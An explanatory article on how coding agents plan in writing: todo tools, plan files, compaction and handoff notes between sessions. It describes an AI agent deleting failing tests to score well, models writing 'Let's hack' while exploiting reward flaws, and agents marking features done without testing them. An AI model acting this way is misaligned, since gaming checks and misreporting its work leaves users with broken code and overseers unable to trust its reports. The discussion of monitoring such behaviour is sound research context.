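# Written planning in coding agents: todo lists, plan files and notes

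## What does it mean for a coding agent to plan in writing?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and continues until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. Well-known examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Devin from Cognition. On longer jobs, these agents often write down a plan, such as a checklist on the user's screen, a document in the project folder or notes for a later session. Written planning is planning whose steps end up as text, whether in a file, a tool request or the reasoning that many models write before they act. In internal planning, the network represents a later step or a goal that shapes its current output but isn't recorded as text.

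Suppose a user asks an agent to move a project of 40 files from JavaScript to TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each function takes and returns. Two of the files hold helper functions that most of the others use. Some files store dates as text and others store them as numbers. The agent has to choose an order of work, settle on one date format, and track which files it has finished. It needs somewhere to keep this information.

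### The loop, the harness and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of OpenAI's agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. In the migration, the agent might run the tests in one cycle, open a file that fails them in the next, and edit that file in the one after.

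The harness is the software around the model in this cycle. It runs the tool calls, manages what text the model receives and supplies its instructions. The model only takes in and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one query to the next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and using the model does not change them. The model seems to remember earlier parts of a session because the harness supplies that text again. Codex sends the whole history with every query. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that Claude's harness likewise has to package all past actions, tool descriptions and instructions afresh at each turn.

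Claude Code saves a log of every message and tool result on the user's disk, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a new session starts without the earlier conversation unless the user reopens it. Only what the harness loads at the start carries over, such as CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the user maintains, and a file of notes that the agent has saved on its own.

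Even within a session, a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes the text the model is producing. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each of the 40 files is 5,000 tokens long, reading them all once fills the older window, and writing the new versions takes another 200,000 tokens. The larger window could hold the whole migration, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot.

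Compaction is one of two ways a harness can continue when context space runs short. It replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, and the same agent continues from there. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a version in which Claude Code has the model summarise the history, keeping design decisions and unsolved bugs and dropping repetitive tool output. Claude Code then adds back the five files the agent opened most recently. Halfway through the migration, the agent would be working from a summary and five files out of forty. Anthropic tells users that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Codex also compacts automatically once a session passes a set length. Among the things it keeps is an encrypted item that the user cannot read, which Bolin writes preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

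In a context reset, the harness starts a fresh agent with an empty context window and gives it a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, and compaction did not fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the company's engineer removed the resets. A reset depends much more than compaction on the quality of the handoff, because the new agent has to rediscover anything the handoff omits from the project or do without it.

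### Four places where a plan can live

The migration plan could sit in any of four places, or in several at once.

| Where the plan sits | How long it lasts | Who can read it | Can the model revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations inside the network | One pass, though later passes can draw on it while the text behind it stays in the window | Nobody directly; researchers can recover parts | No, it can only compute new ones |
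| Reasoning trace | One turn or many, depending on the model | The company that runs the model; users get a summary or nothing | It can add a correction but cannot change earlier text |
| Todo tool's list | Normally the session | The user, the harness and the model | Yes, by calling the tool again |
| Plan file on disk | Until someone deletes it | Anyone with access to the folder, including later sessions and other agents | Yes, and so can anyone else |

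Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to each token. While the agent writes the first lines of a converted helper file, its activations might already represent that thirty other files will need dates as numbers. But the agent can do only a limited amount of reasoning in its activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this is so for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. Each pass runs through a fixed sequence of layers, and information from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through text at some point.

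The reasoning trace is that text. In it, the migration agent might compare two orders of work, notice that converting the helpers last would break something, and change course. How long the trace remains available depends on the model. For older Claude models, Anthropic's interface drops earlier traces when the user sends a new message. It keeps them by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, among others. OpenAI made a similar change with its GPT-5.6 models. Even when traces are dropped between turns, a trace can guide a long stretch of work, because one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

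Users never get the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that, depending on the settings, they receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy that the harness must send back unaltered. There are also limits on where the encrypted copy can be used. OpenAI's models cannot reuse reasoning from a different model family. On several recent Claude models, only the account that produced a trace, or a linked one, can use it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. A user who changes model family halfway through the migration therefore loses whatever the agent worked out in its trace and did not record elsewhere.

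A todo tool lets the model write a list of steps and update their status. Claude Code has TodoWrite and Codex has update_plan. In August 2026, Codex stopped offering its tool by default, and Claude Code did the same for its newer models. For the migration, the list might have five entries, from "convert the two helper files" to "run the full test suite". The harness receives the list as structured data, so it can show it to the user and add it back to the model's context. Hodgson (2025), in *Same Model, Different Results*, intercepted the traffic between Claude Code and its model and found that the harness inserted the current list at the end of the context from time to time.

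A plan file can hold much more than a checklist. The agent might keep a document called MIGRATION.md with the goal, the order of work, the decision to store dates as numbers and the reason for it, and a warning about one test that failed before the migration began. A colleague or another company's agent can open it. But the file affects the model only when the harness or the agent reads it into the context, and nothing ensures that it stays accurate. If the user converts two files by hand, the plan still lists them as unfinished until someone or an agent updates it.

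The harness can also affect whether a plan file exists. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code's instructions used to tell the model not to create planning documents unless the user asked for them. Yet Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before editing anything, relied heavily on plan files. So the absence of a plan file is poor evidence of what a model would do without instructions from the harness.

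### Storing decisions and working them out

An agent may write to record a decision it has already made or to reach one. "Dates become numbers; 23 files done" is a record. The agent is still deciding when it writes a paragraph that compares text with numbers for the dates and notes that two files sort by date, which is easier with numbers. Hodgson suspects that Claude Code's todo list serves both purposes. He thinks it prompts the model to think a solution through at the start, much as a reasoning trace does, and later keeps the plan within the model's attention. This is his guess from watching the product, and he has no test that separates the two effects.

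An agent may need a written plan for storage even when it doesn't need writing to work the plan out. A strong model may produce the right order for the migration at once, so writing it down doesn't improve the choice. But after compaction, even a strong model can't recover a decision that the summary dropped. The project folder helps a little. Converted files end in .ts and the rest still end in .js, so the agent can see how far the work has got. The folder doesn't record why dates are stored as numbers, or that the agent tried an approach on file 12 and gave up.

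Conversely, one tangled file may require pages of reasoning that nobody needs again once the converted code passes its tests.

As models improve and can work out more without writing, they have less use for a list that helps them think. They still need notes for anything that must outlast the context window. Larger windows reduce that need, but only up to the point where recall starts to suffer, and they don't help a new session, which starts empty.

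### What training rewards, and why the location matters

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Long-horizon training does this with tasks of many steps, where the reward often comes only at the end. For the migration, the reward might be 1 if every test passes after the last file and 0 otherwise, which doesn't measure the plan itself. Korbak and colleagues point out that such training shapes the reasoning trace, much like activations, only through its contribution to the final result. The same should hold for todo lists and notes. If the context window fills before file 40 and runs with good notes succeed more often, training strengthens note-taking. If the model does just as well without a list, training doesn't encourage it to write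 one. Developers can also score the reasoning itself, for instance for being short or using valid steps, but Korbak and colleagues warn that this may make the trace a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

Where planning happens also matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which supplied the standard vocabulary, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the network's weights. It may produce a network that is also an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, whose objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. Inner alignment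 is the problem of making the two objectives match. A network that represents a later step without comparing alternatives against a goal is not an optimizer under this definition.

Suppose training rewarded the migration agent for passing tests, and it now searches for whatever makes tests pass. Deleting the three tests that still fail would score well. If the agent has to write out its plan, a person or a monitoring program has a chance to read "remove failing tests" before the agent does it, whereas the deletion is the first visible sign if the search runs entirely in activations.

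The example is plausible. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models that exploited flaws in their reward wrote "Let's hack" in their traces. They also warn that relying on traces has limits, because a trace can contain harmless reasoning while the rest stays in the model's activations, some harmful acts need little planning, and fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models learn to do more of it internally. Todo lists and plan files probably deserve more caution than traces, because the model writes them for someone to read, and training that rewards output for looking helpful can shape them directly.

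## How does a todo list inside an agent session work?

The model calls a todo tool the way it calls the tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, but the call doesn't change the project. Claude Code and Codex have such a tool, as does Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal.

### One update, from call to context

Claude Code's original todo tool was TodoWrite. *Claude Code Tools* (2025), a listing made with Hodgson's interception method, reproduces the tool's description as the model received it on 9 December 2025. TodoWrite takes one argument, a list of items, and each item has three fields:

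- `content` states the step as an instruction, such as "Run tests".
- `activeForm` states the same step as something under way, such as "Running tests", for display while the agent works on it.
- `status` has one of three values: `pending` for a step the agent has not started, `in_progress` for the current step and `completed` for a finished one.

Suppose the agent that is migrating 40 files to TypeScript has just finished the two helper files. Its next call might look like this, cut to three of its five steps:

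```
{"todos": [
  {"content": "Convert the two helper files",
   "activeForm": "Converting the two helper files",
   "status": "completed"},
  {"content": "Convert the other 38 files",
   "activeForm": "Converting the other 38 files",
   "status": "in_progress"},
  {"content": "Run the full test suite",
   "activeForm": "Running the full test suite",
   "status": "pending"}
]}
```

The model writes the todo list as a tool call, generating it token by token as it would generate code. The harness recognises the call and stores the list, which takes very little code. For example, *claude-agent 0.2.25*, an outside developer's reimplementation of the tool published on docs.rs, overwrites the old list with the new one, then returns "Todo list updated" and the numbered steps to the model.

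The harness also shows the list to the user. When OpenAI first gave Codex a todo tool, in the code change *Initial planning tool*, the program printed a progress bar above the steps and marked finished steps with a tick, the current one with a triangle and the rest with an empty circle. Gemini CLI shows the current step above the box where the user types, according to Google's *Todo tool (write_todos)*. An agent can also send its list to a separate program, such as a code editor, using the common format defined in Agent Client Protocol's *Agent Plan*.

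Finally, the harness appends the call and its acknowledgement to the context and queries the model again. The list is now near the end of the model's input. As the agent opens a file, edits it and runs a test, each result pushes the list further back until the model writes a new version. The old versions stay in the context, so after five updates it contains six lists, five of them out of date.

If the harness kept a single list near the top of the context and edited it in place, the context would be tidier but queries would cost more. Model providers store their computation for a prompt and charge less if the next prompt begins with the same text. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) gives prices for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet of $0.30 per million tokens for cached text and $3 for fresh text. Ji, a co-founder of the general-purpose agent Manus, warns that changing one token can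 void the discount for everything after it. If a harness edited a list near the start of a 100,000-token context, the next query would cost about 30 cents instead of 3. Ji therefore advises developers to add to the context and avoid altering what is already there.

### Rules that the code does not enforce

Most of TodoWrite's behaviour comes from its description, which is several pages long. Anthropic instructs the model to use the tool for tasks with three or more distinct steps, for requests that contain several tasks, and whenever the user asks for a list. It also instructs the model to skip the tool for a single simple job, such as adding a comment to one function.

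The description includes worked examples. In one, a user wants to rename a function throughout a project. The agent first searches the project, finds 15 uses in 8 files, and then makes a list with an entry for each file so that it misses none. In another, the user asks for a dark mode and wants the tests and the build run at the end. The last entry on the agent's list is to run them and fix any failures, although the user had only implied the fixing.

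Under the status rules, the model should mark a step as in progress before starting it, keep exactly one step in progress at a time, and mark each step completed as soon as it is done. It must not mark a step completed while tests fail, errors remain or the work is unfinished. If the model is blocked, it should leave the step in progress and add a new one that describes the obstacle. Anthropic encourages the model to use the todo tool when in doubt, but elsewhere in the same listing forbids using it during a git commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history.

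These rules are requests that the model can ignore. TodoWrite's input format rules out empty fields and any fourth status, but it lets the model submit a list with five steps in progress. Jared Zoneraich, founder of PromptLayer, examined Claude Code from the outside for his 2025 talk *How Claude Code Works*. *Claude Code Todo Tool*, a page of notes that draws on his account, describes the rules as "purely prompt-based". According to the notes, this works only because models had become good enough at following instructions, and it would have failed a year earlier.

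Other developers use code to enforce the rule that only one step can be in progress. Spring (2026), whose Spring AI software helps programmers build agents, offers a version of the tool with this limit, and the docs.rs reimplementation returns an error to the model if it submits two such steps. These checks only count statuses, so the list is still the model's own account of its progress. The docs.rs code accepts "Run the full test suite: completed" from an agent that never ran a test, because the code has no access to the tests.

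OpenAI wrote similar instructions for Codex's tool, `update_plan`. A version of them appears in AGCodex, a renamed, independent copy of Codex. Steps should be at most five to seven words each, and exactly one should be in progress until everything is done. OpenAI is more relaxed than Anthropic about when to tick steps off. The model may mark several at once, or all of them if one pass of work completes the plan. OpenAI is stricter about what goes into a plan. One of its examples of a weak plan is "Create CLI tool", "Add Markdown parser", "Convert to HTML". The stronger plan for the same job names the library and adds a step for handling invalid files. The model should also leave out anything it can't do. The earliest version of the instructions gave the example of an agent planning to merge its own pull request.

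### Reminders when the list goes stale

Early versions of Claude Code needed regular reminders in addition to the todo tool and its rules. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, reports that the developers introduced TodoWrite to keep the model on track, but it still often forgot what it had to do, so they had the harness insert a reminder of the goal every five turns.

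A reminder is text that the harness, not the user, adds to the context. MinusX's *Decoding Claude Code* reproduces one that Claude Code used when the list was empty. In it, Anthropic tells the model that the list is empty, suggests TodoWrite if the current work would benefit, and lets the model ignore the message otherwise. Anthropic also tells the model twice not to mention the reminder to the user. Hodgson found that the harness also inserted the current list from time to time.

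A harness can use a simple counter to decide when to remind the model about its list. In Learn Claude Code's *TodoWrite*, the harness counts the rounds since the model last updated the list and, after three, attaches a reminder to the next tool result. Tool results suit this because each new one arrives at the end of the context. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who writes about building agents, recommends also using them to restate the overall objective and the status of each step, give a hint after a failed call, or report something that changed in the background.

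However, Anthropic reported that as models improved, repeated reminders of the list led Claude to treat it as binding, even when it had found a reason to change course. This was the team's impression of its own product, though researchers have also tested periodic reminders in experiments. If the migration agent discovers at file 20 that the date format was a poor choice, it should rewrite the plan, but a reminder that shows "Convert the other 38 files" as the current step encourages it to carry on.

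### How can a tool that does nothing change behaviour?

By ordinary software standards, a todo tool does very little. Ronacher writes that Claude Code's version only takes the agent's list and echoes it back. OpenAI's programmers wrote in a comment in the code for `update_plan` (docs.rs hosts a copy) that the function "doesn't do anything useful" except give the model a structured way to record a plan that other programs can display.

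The call can still affect what the model does next, because a language model computes each new token from all the text in its context, including text it wrote itself. Suppose the migration agent is on its sixtieth tool call and a test has just failed because two files sort by date. The latest text in the context is an error message about sorting, so the model may well trace that error through other files. If the agent first updates its list, the latest text also includes the step it was working on and a new pending step, "Fix date sorting". The update changes only the model's input, but it makes the model more likely to continue with the next file.

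Ji designed Manus to use this effect. On complex tasks, Manus created a file called todo.md and rewrote it as it went, ticking off finished steps. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, long enough for the model to drift off topic or forget an earlier goal. Each rewrite put the whole plan back at the end of the context, where Ji expected the model to give it more weight. He calls this reciting the objectives. It is meant to avoid the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information near either end.

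Ji's explanation fits how these models work, but he reports no comparison of runs with and without the file. His account and Anthropic's account of TodoWrite both come from people who built a product and watched it closely.

Companies also disagree about whom the list is for. Google says Gemini CLI's tool lets the user see the plan and makes the agent less likely to lose track of its goal. In its first instructions for `update_plan`, OpenAI told the model to keep the plan "so you can follow your progress". Its later instructions mostly present the plan as a way to show the user that the agent has understood the task. Anthropic mentions both tracking and display, and tells the model that a list helps to "demonstrate thoroughness to the user". A list may serve only one of these purposes. A user may want a progress display from a model that would work just as well without one, and an agent running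 unwatched overnight might still benefit from restating its goal.

### Rewriting the list or editing it

With TodoWrite, the model has to rewrite the whole list to tick off a single step. Anthropic later replaced it with four tools that act on single items: TaskCreate, TaskUpdate, TaskGet and TaskList. These tools and those of Codex and Gemini CLI differ in what each call contains and in how the model abandons a step.

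| Tool | What one call contains | Statuses | How the model drops a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TodoWrite (Claude Code) | The whole list | pending, in progress, completed | Leaves it out of the next list |
| Task tools (Claude Code) | One new task, or changes to one task | pending, in progress, completed, deleted | Sets its status to deleted |
| `update_plan` (Codex) | The whole plan, with an optional explanation | pending, in progress, completed | Sends revised steps and should explain the change |
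| `write_todos` (Gemini CLI) | The whole list | pending, in progress, completed, cancelled | Marks it cancelled |

The last column matters to anyone who reviews the agent's work. If the migration agent rewrites its list with TodoWrite and drops "Run the full test suite", the user has to compare the two lists to notice. In Gemini CLI, the model can keep the step on the list and mark it "cancelled".

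To update a single task, the model has to supply the task's identifier, which the harness assigns and returns when the model calls TaskCreate. Models sometimes get the format slightly wrong. Anthropic documents that Claude Code repairs some of these errors, such as a call that names the field `task_id` instead of `taskId`. TodoWrite doesn't use identifiers, so it avoids this problem.

The reason Anthropic gave for the change was coordination between agents, not cost. Claude Opus 4.5 had become much better at using subagents, which are separate agents that the main one starts for parts of a job, and several agents could not easily coordinate through one agent's private list. Tasks let subagents share updates, and one task can depend on another. In the migration, "Convert the other 38 files" could become four tasks for four subagents, each of which depends on "Convert the two helper files".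 TodoWrite could express that dependency only through the order of the items. Anthropic had also complained that Claude treated the todo list as fixed, and it emphasises that the model can alter and delete tasks.

### What the updates cost

Editing a todo list takes fewer tokens than rewriting it. Suppose a ten-step list is 200 tokens long. Writing it once and rewriting it 20 times produces 21 × 200 = 4,200 output tokens, while writing it once and making 20 edits of 30 tokens each produces 200 + 600 = 800. Both totals are small relative to a 200,000-token context window, at 2.1% and 0.4%.

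Everything the model writes becomes input for later queries. Suppose the agent makes 100 queries after creating the list and updates it on every fifth one. Over the session, the model re-reads about 210,000 tokens of old lists if each update rewrites the list, and about 48,500 if each update edits it. At Ji's price for cached text, this costs roughly six cents with rewrites and one and a half cents with edits.

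The larger expense comes from updates that need a query of their own. If the context averages 100,000 tokens, 20 extra queries re-read two million tokens, which takes time and costs about 60 cents even at the cached price. Editing single items instead of rewriting the list doesn't help, because 20 edits need as many calls as 20 rewrites. Sending the update in the same reply as other work does help, since Claude Code lets the model make several tool calls at once.

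In October 2025, three months after recommending the todo.md file, Ji said in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering* that Manus no longer used it. In the logs of some tasks from March or April 2025, he said, perhaps a third of the actions were updates to the list. Schmid (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2*, reports this as about 30% of tokens wasted, but Ji's estimate was of actions, and an action that updates a short list may use few tokens.

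Manus now has a separate planner agent, which the main agent calls as a tool. According to Schmid, the plan enters the main agent's context only when it is needed. Ji also sees a benefit in having a second agent, possibly running on a different model, look at the work from outside. He told the audience that the earlier method, a todo.md file, "still works" and can give good results, but uses more tokens.

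Shorter updates have a drawback if Ji's explanation of the file is right. A full rewrite restates the whole plan at the end of the context, while a 30-token edit restates almost none of it. After the migration agent marks task 4 as completed, the latest text contains little about the remaining tasks or the purpose of the job. Claude can call TaskList to put the whole list back at the end of the context. The harness supplies the text, so the model doesn't have to generate it, but the call still takes a step in the agent's loop.

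### Approving a plan before any edit

A todo list appears while the agent works. The user can read it and interrupt, but the agent does not wait for approval. In plan mode, the agent first studies the project and proposes a plan, and starts editing only after the user approves it.

In the December 2025 version of Claude Code, the model wrote the plan to a file and then called a tool named ExitPlanMode. The tool took no arguments; the harness read the plan from the file and showed it to the user for approval. Anthropic instructed the model to call ExitPlanMode only for tasks that required writing code, and to settle unclear points first with another tool, AskUserQuestion. That tool presented one to four questions with two to four suggested answers each. The model then revised the file to match the user's answers.

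Anthropic first tried putting a list of questions in ExitPlanMode along with the plan. This confused Claude, because the user's answers could contradict the plan, and it was unclear whether Claude should then call the tool again. The separate question tool pauses the agent's loop until the user answers.

GitHub added a similar mode to Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, in January 2026. The user switches it on with a keyboard shortcut, answers the agent's questions about scope and design, and reviews the plan in a separate panel before telling the agent to begin. Codex also has a plan mode, in which the model puts its proposal in a marked block, at most one per turn. The harness displays the proposal as a separate item and can rebuild it when the user resumes the session.

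Approval is most useful for decisions that are easy to change early but hard to change late. If the migration plan is to convert dates to text, a user who knows that two files sort by date can correct this with one sentence. If the user notices only after 30 files have been converted, the agent may have to redo many of them. The user would probably not have spotted the problem in a todo list, because the step "Convert the other 38 files" is the same whichever date format the agent chose.

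## How do plan files and notes carry work from one session to the next?

If the user approves the migration plan but closes the session with 18 of the 40 files still to convert, the todo list is normally lost, and the next session has to continue from what it finds on disk. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a way to prepare files for the next session. OpenAI's agent puts everything into one long document, while Anthropic's agents keep a short log and a separate checklist.

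### OpenAI's ExecPlan

An execution plan, or ExecPlan, is a document that an agent writes before a large task and updates as it works. An OpenAI engineer with the account name friel-openai added the format to the company's public collection of examples after a talk at its 2025 developer conference. The aim was to keep agents on task for hours. *ExecPlans and PLANS.md* (2026), a guide for Codex users, reports that agents have worked for seven hours or more from a single prompt.

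The guide uses the name PLANS.md for the plan itself, but in OpenAI's version PLANS.md contains the rules for writing plans, and each large task gets its own plan. In a tutorial on modernising old code, OpenAI recommends adding a pointer to these rules in AGENTS.md, the file of standing project instructions that Codex reads.

The main rule is to write the plan for a reader who knows nothing about the work. According to a copy of OpenAI's text in *AI Prompts, Patterns, and Rules*, a public bookmark collection, the agent should assume its reader is a complete beginner who has only the project's current files and the plan. A step such as "convert the helpers as agreed" is not enough, because the next agent doesn't know what was agreed. The plan has to give the paths of the two helper files and the command that runs the tests, and define any term the project uses in its own way.

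OpenAI also has a version, *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, for its Python toolkit for building agents. This version requires a plan for new features, work across several files and anything likely to take more than about an hour. The agent can skip the plan for a typo fix, but must give a reason for skipping one on a substantial task.

The agent has to keep four "living" sections current while it works. A forum user listed them in *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*, a partial reconstruction from screenshots. Halfway through the migration, they might contain the following:

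- Progress: the two helper files and 20 others are done, and 18 remain.
- Surprises & Discoveries: two files sort by date, and a test of currency rounding failed before the migration began.
- Decision Log: dates become numbers, because numbers are easier to sort.
- Outcomes & Retrospective: nothing yet, since this section compares the result with the goal.

A todo list records only progress, which the agent could mostly work out from the project folder anyway. The agent could rediscover any surprises by repeating the work that led to them, but the reason for a decision may be lost for good.

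When the agent revises the plan, it must update every section the change affects. Otherwise the Decision Log might specify dates as numbers while an early step still specifies text, and an agent starting a new session would have to guess which instruction is newer. OpenAI also instructs the agent to continue to the next milestone without asking the user, so it can write code from the outdated instruction before anyone notices the contradiction.

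### Anthropic's initializer and feature list

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post on its engineering blog, compared an agent's work across sessions to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop across many context windows, could not build a good copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request, even with compaction.

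Anthropic observed that the agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context partway through a feature. The agent in the next session then had to guess what had happened from half-written, undocumented code, and spent much of its time getting the application to run again. Later in the project, a new agent would sometimes see that much of the application worked and declare the job finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of the post, gives the example of an agent that tests individual pieces of code and misses a fault in the user interface.

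Anthropic's solution starts with a session that sets up the project. This initializer agent has its own prompt and creates these files:

- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application and runs some basic tests.
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each agent has done.
- `feature_list.json`, a list of everything the finished application should do.

The initializer also makes a first git commit, which shows what files it added.

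For the copy of claude.ai, the feature list had more than 200 entries. Each contains a description, the steps for checking it and a field called `passes`. An entry for the migration might look like this:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "The invoice page lists the newest invoice first",
  "steps": [
    "Start the application",
    "Open the invoice page",
    "Check that the dates run from newest to oldest"
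  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The initializer sets every entry to `false`, including those for features that nobody has started. A later agent inclined to declare the project finished will then see, for example, 150 failing entries in the file. Starting from `false` also means that forgetting to update the list does little harm. If an agent finishes a feature but leaves its entry unchanged, the next agent wastes time checking something that already works, but no feature goes missing as a result.

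The steps address the missing tests by describing what a person would do in the running application. But the agent that writes the code also changes `passes` to `true`, so the entry, like one in a todo list, is the model's own account of its work.

Anthropic chose JSON, a strict format for structured data, for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, which is text with light formatting. AI Engineer, in its notes on a talk by Anthropic staff, adds that an agent can still damage the list.

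*How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, by ZhiKe AI, describes the routine that every session after the initializer's follows. The agent confirms which folder it is in, then reads the progress file and the feature list. It runs `init.sh` at the start to find out whether the last session left the project broken. Then it works on a single feature. Anthropic asks it to stop in a "clean state", meaning the code has no major bugs and another developer could build on it without tidying up first.

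The one-feature rule is the main way to keep the agent from attempting everything at once. If the agent runs out of context partway through, the next session starts with one unfinished feature and can go back to the last commit. Anthropic later built a harness with separate planner, generator and evaluator agents, but the handoff files from November 2025 are still the clearest published example of how one session can pass information to the next.

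### Three sessions of the migration

The migration would need a slightly different feature list than a website would. Suppose the initializer writes 42 entries, one for each of the 40 files and each of the two pages that sort by date. Session 1 only sets up the project, and the other two convert files.

| File | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-progress.txt` | No files converted. The currency test already fails; leave it alone. Start with the helpers. | 22 files converted, including the helpers. Dates are now numbers because two files sort by date. The automatic converter broke file 12, so I converted it by hand. | All 40 files converted. The currency test still fails, as it did at the start. |
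| `feature_list.json` | 0 of 42 passing | 22 of 42 passing | 42 of 42 passing |
| Git history | One commit with the new files | 22 more commits, one per converted file | 18 more commits |

When session 3 begins, the feature list shows that 18 files and both sorted pages are left. The progress file records the date format and a reason not to try the converter again. The agent can ignore the one failing test that `init.sh` reports.

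If the agent in session 2 leaves the warning about the currency test out of its update, the agent in session 3 will see the test fail but won't be able to tell from the notes whether the migration caused the failure. It could find out in a few minutes by running the test on the first commit. If it doesn't, it might change how the application rounds money, which the user never asked for.

A missing note about file 12 would do less damage. Git contains the version that worked but probably no record of the failed attempt, so in session 3 the agent may run the converter again, break another file and lose some time.

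A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose one helper file still returns dates as text, so the sorting test fails on some data, and session 2 writes, "The sorting test fails at random. Run it again." Without the note, session 3 would probably investigate the failure, but the note gives it a reason not to. Later readers of the log inherit the mistake, and the advice looks better established each time a session repeats it.

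An error in the feature list could stay hidden even longer. If session 2 marks the invoice page as passing without opening it, session 3 won't return to the page, because it picks its work from the entries marked as failing. The migration then ends with all 42 entries marked as passing and the invoice page in the wrong order.

The harness can catch some of this with little extra work. If `init.sh` runs the full test suite, session 3 gets fresh evidence about the code before it relies on the log. But tests don't check the reasons for decisions. If the progress file wrongly stated that the user had asked for dates as text, no test would reveal the mistake.

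### Plan files in public projects

Few developers publish plans of this kind. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub on 14 May 2026. They looked in the folders where Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor might store plans. They found 85 plan files in 10 projects, with 72 in Cursor's folder, 13 in Claude Code's and none in Gemini CLI's.

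A single Salesforce project supplied 66 of the 85 files. One developer committed 64 of those and three more in a related project, which is 79% of the sample, so the study largely describes one developer's habits.

The plans averaged 876 words, and the longest had more than 5,000. Implementation steps were included in 54 plans, the files or places to change in 46, and tests or other checks in 40. The most common kind of work was restructuring or migrating code. In one project, a plan for moving automated tests from one service to another listed the configuration files involved and required the new set-up to work before anyone retired the old one.

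Only 21 plans had a section on constraints and decisions, the closest match to an ExecPlan's Decision Log, and 18 had one on analysis or findings, the closest match to its Surprises & Discoveries section.

Most of the plans also weren't living documents in OpenAI's sense. Of the 85, 78 were committed to Git only once, with no later revision, and Abubakar and colleagues conclude that most were short-lived records of a task. Some updates may be missing from Git, since a developer can revise a plan many times before committing it. The search also missed plans that developers kept on their own machines or in general folders such as `docs/`, and it provides little evidence about private company code.

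It is unknown whether these plans improved the resulting work, which Abubakar and colleagues call the most pressing open question. They propose comparing changes made with and without a plan in the Salesforce project, by how long developers took to accept them and how often they later reversed them. The comparison would have to account for who wrote each change and how large it was, since developers may write plans mainly for hard tasks.

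### Memory in Devin

ExecPlans and progress files stay in the project folder, whereas Cognition has built features that keep information between sessions inside Devin itself.

Once a task has gone well, the user can tell Devin to run it on a schedule. Cognition says that Devin maintains state between runs so that each session continues from the last. This would suit a weekly check for outdated software packages, because the agent needs a record of the updates it has already proposed.

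Devin Bots are for longer projects. AI Engineer's directory *AI software engineering agents* describes a bot as an agent that keeps context across sessions, delegates tasks to several Devins and checks their results. Cognition used one to build its Android app. The bot filed tickets, gave each to a separate Devin session and merged the changes that passed automated checks and code review. Like an entry in Anthropic's feature list, each ticket has to describe what to build for an agent that starts with an empty context.

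Cognition needed written handoffs within a session too. In Fusion, a mode it brought to Devin's desktop and command-line versions in September 2026, a lead agent plans and reviews while a cheaper agent writes the code. The two keep separate histories and exchange task briefs, results and feedback. If the lead agent leaves the date format out of a brief, the cheaper agent has the same problem as a new session with an incomplete progress file.

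On 5 October 2026, Cognition announced a memory feature on Devin's blog that carries what Devin has learned about how a user works from one session to the next. A daily background process called "dreaming" improves the index of those memories. Cognition's description focuses more on the user than the job. The feature is well suited to remembering a preference for small sets of changes, for example. A note that 18 files remain to be converted is useful for only a day or two, so it is better kept in a plan file in the project.

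### How errors pass from session to session

Without shared notes, agents can learn the same thing over and over. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) examined 107 sessions in which agents worked on one project, a toolkit from the software company Vercel. In 59 of them, across 40 tasks, the agents discovered that they had to build part of the project before its tests would run. Dolezal's company, Dosu, sells a product that stores such findings, so it has an interest in the result. But it also reported faults in its own saved pages, including incorrect file paths and a claim that its citation did not support.

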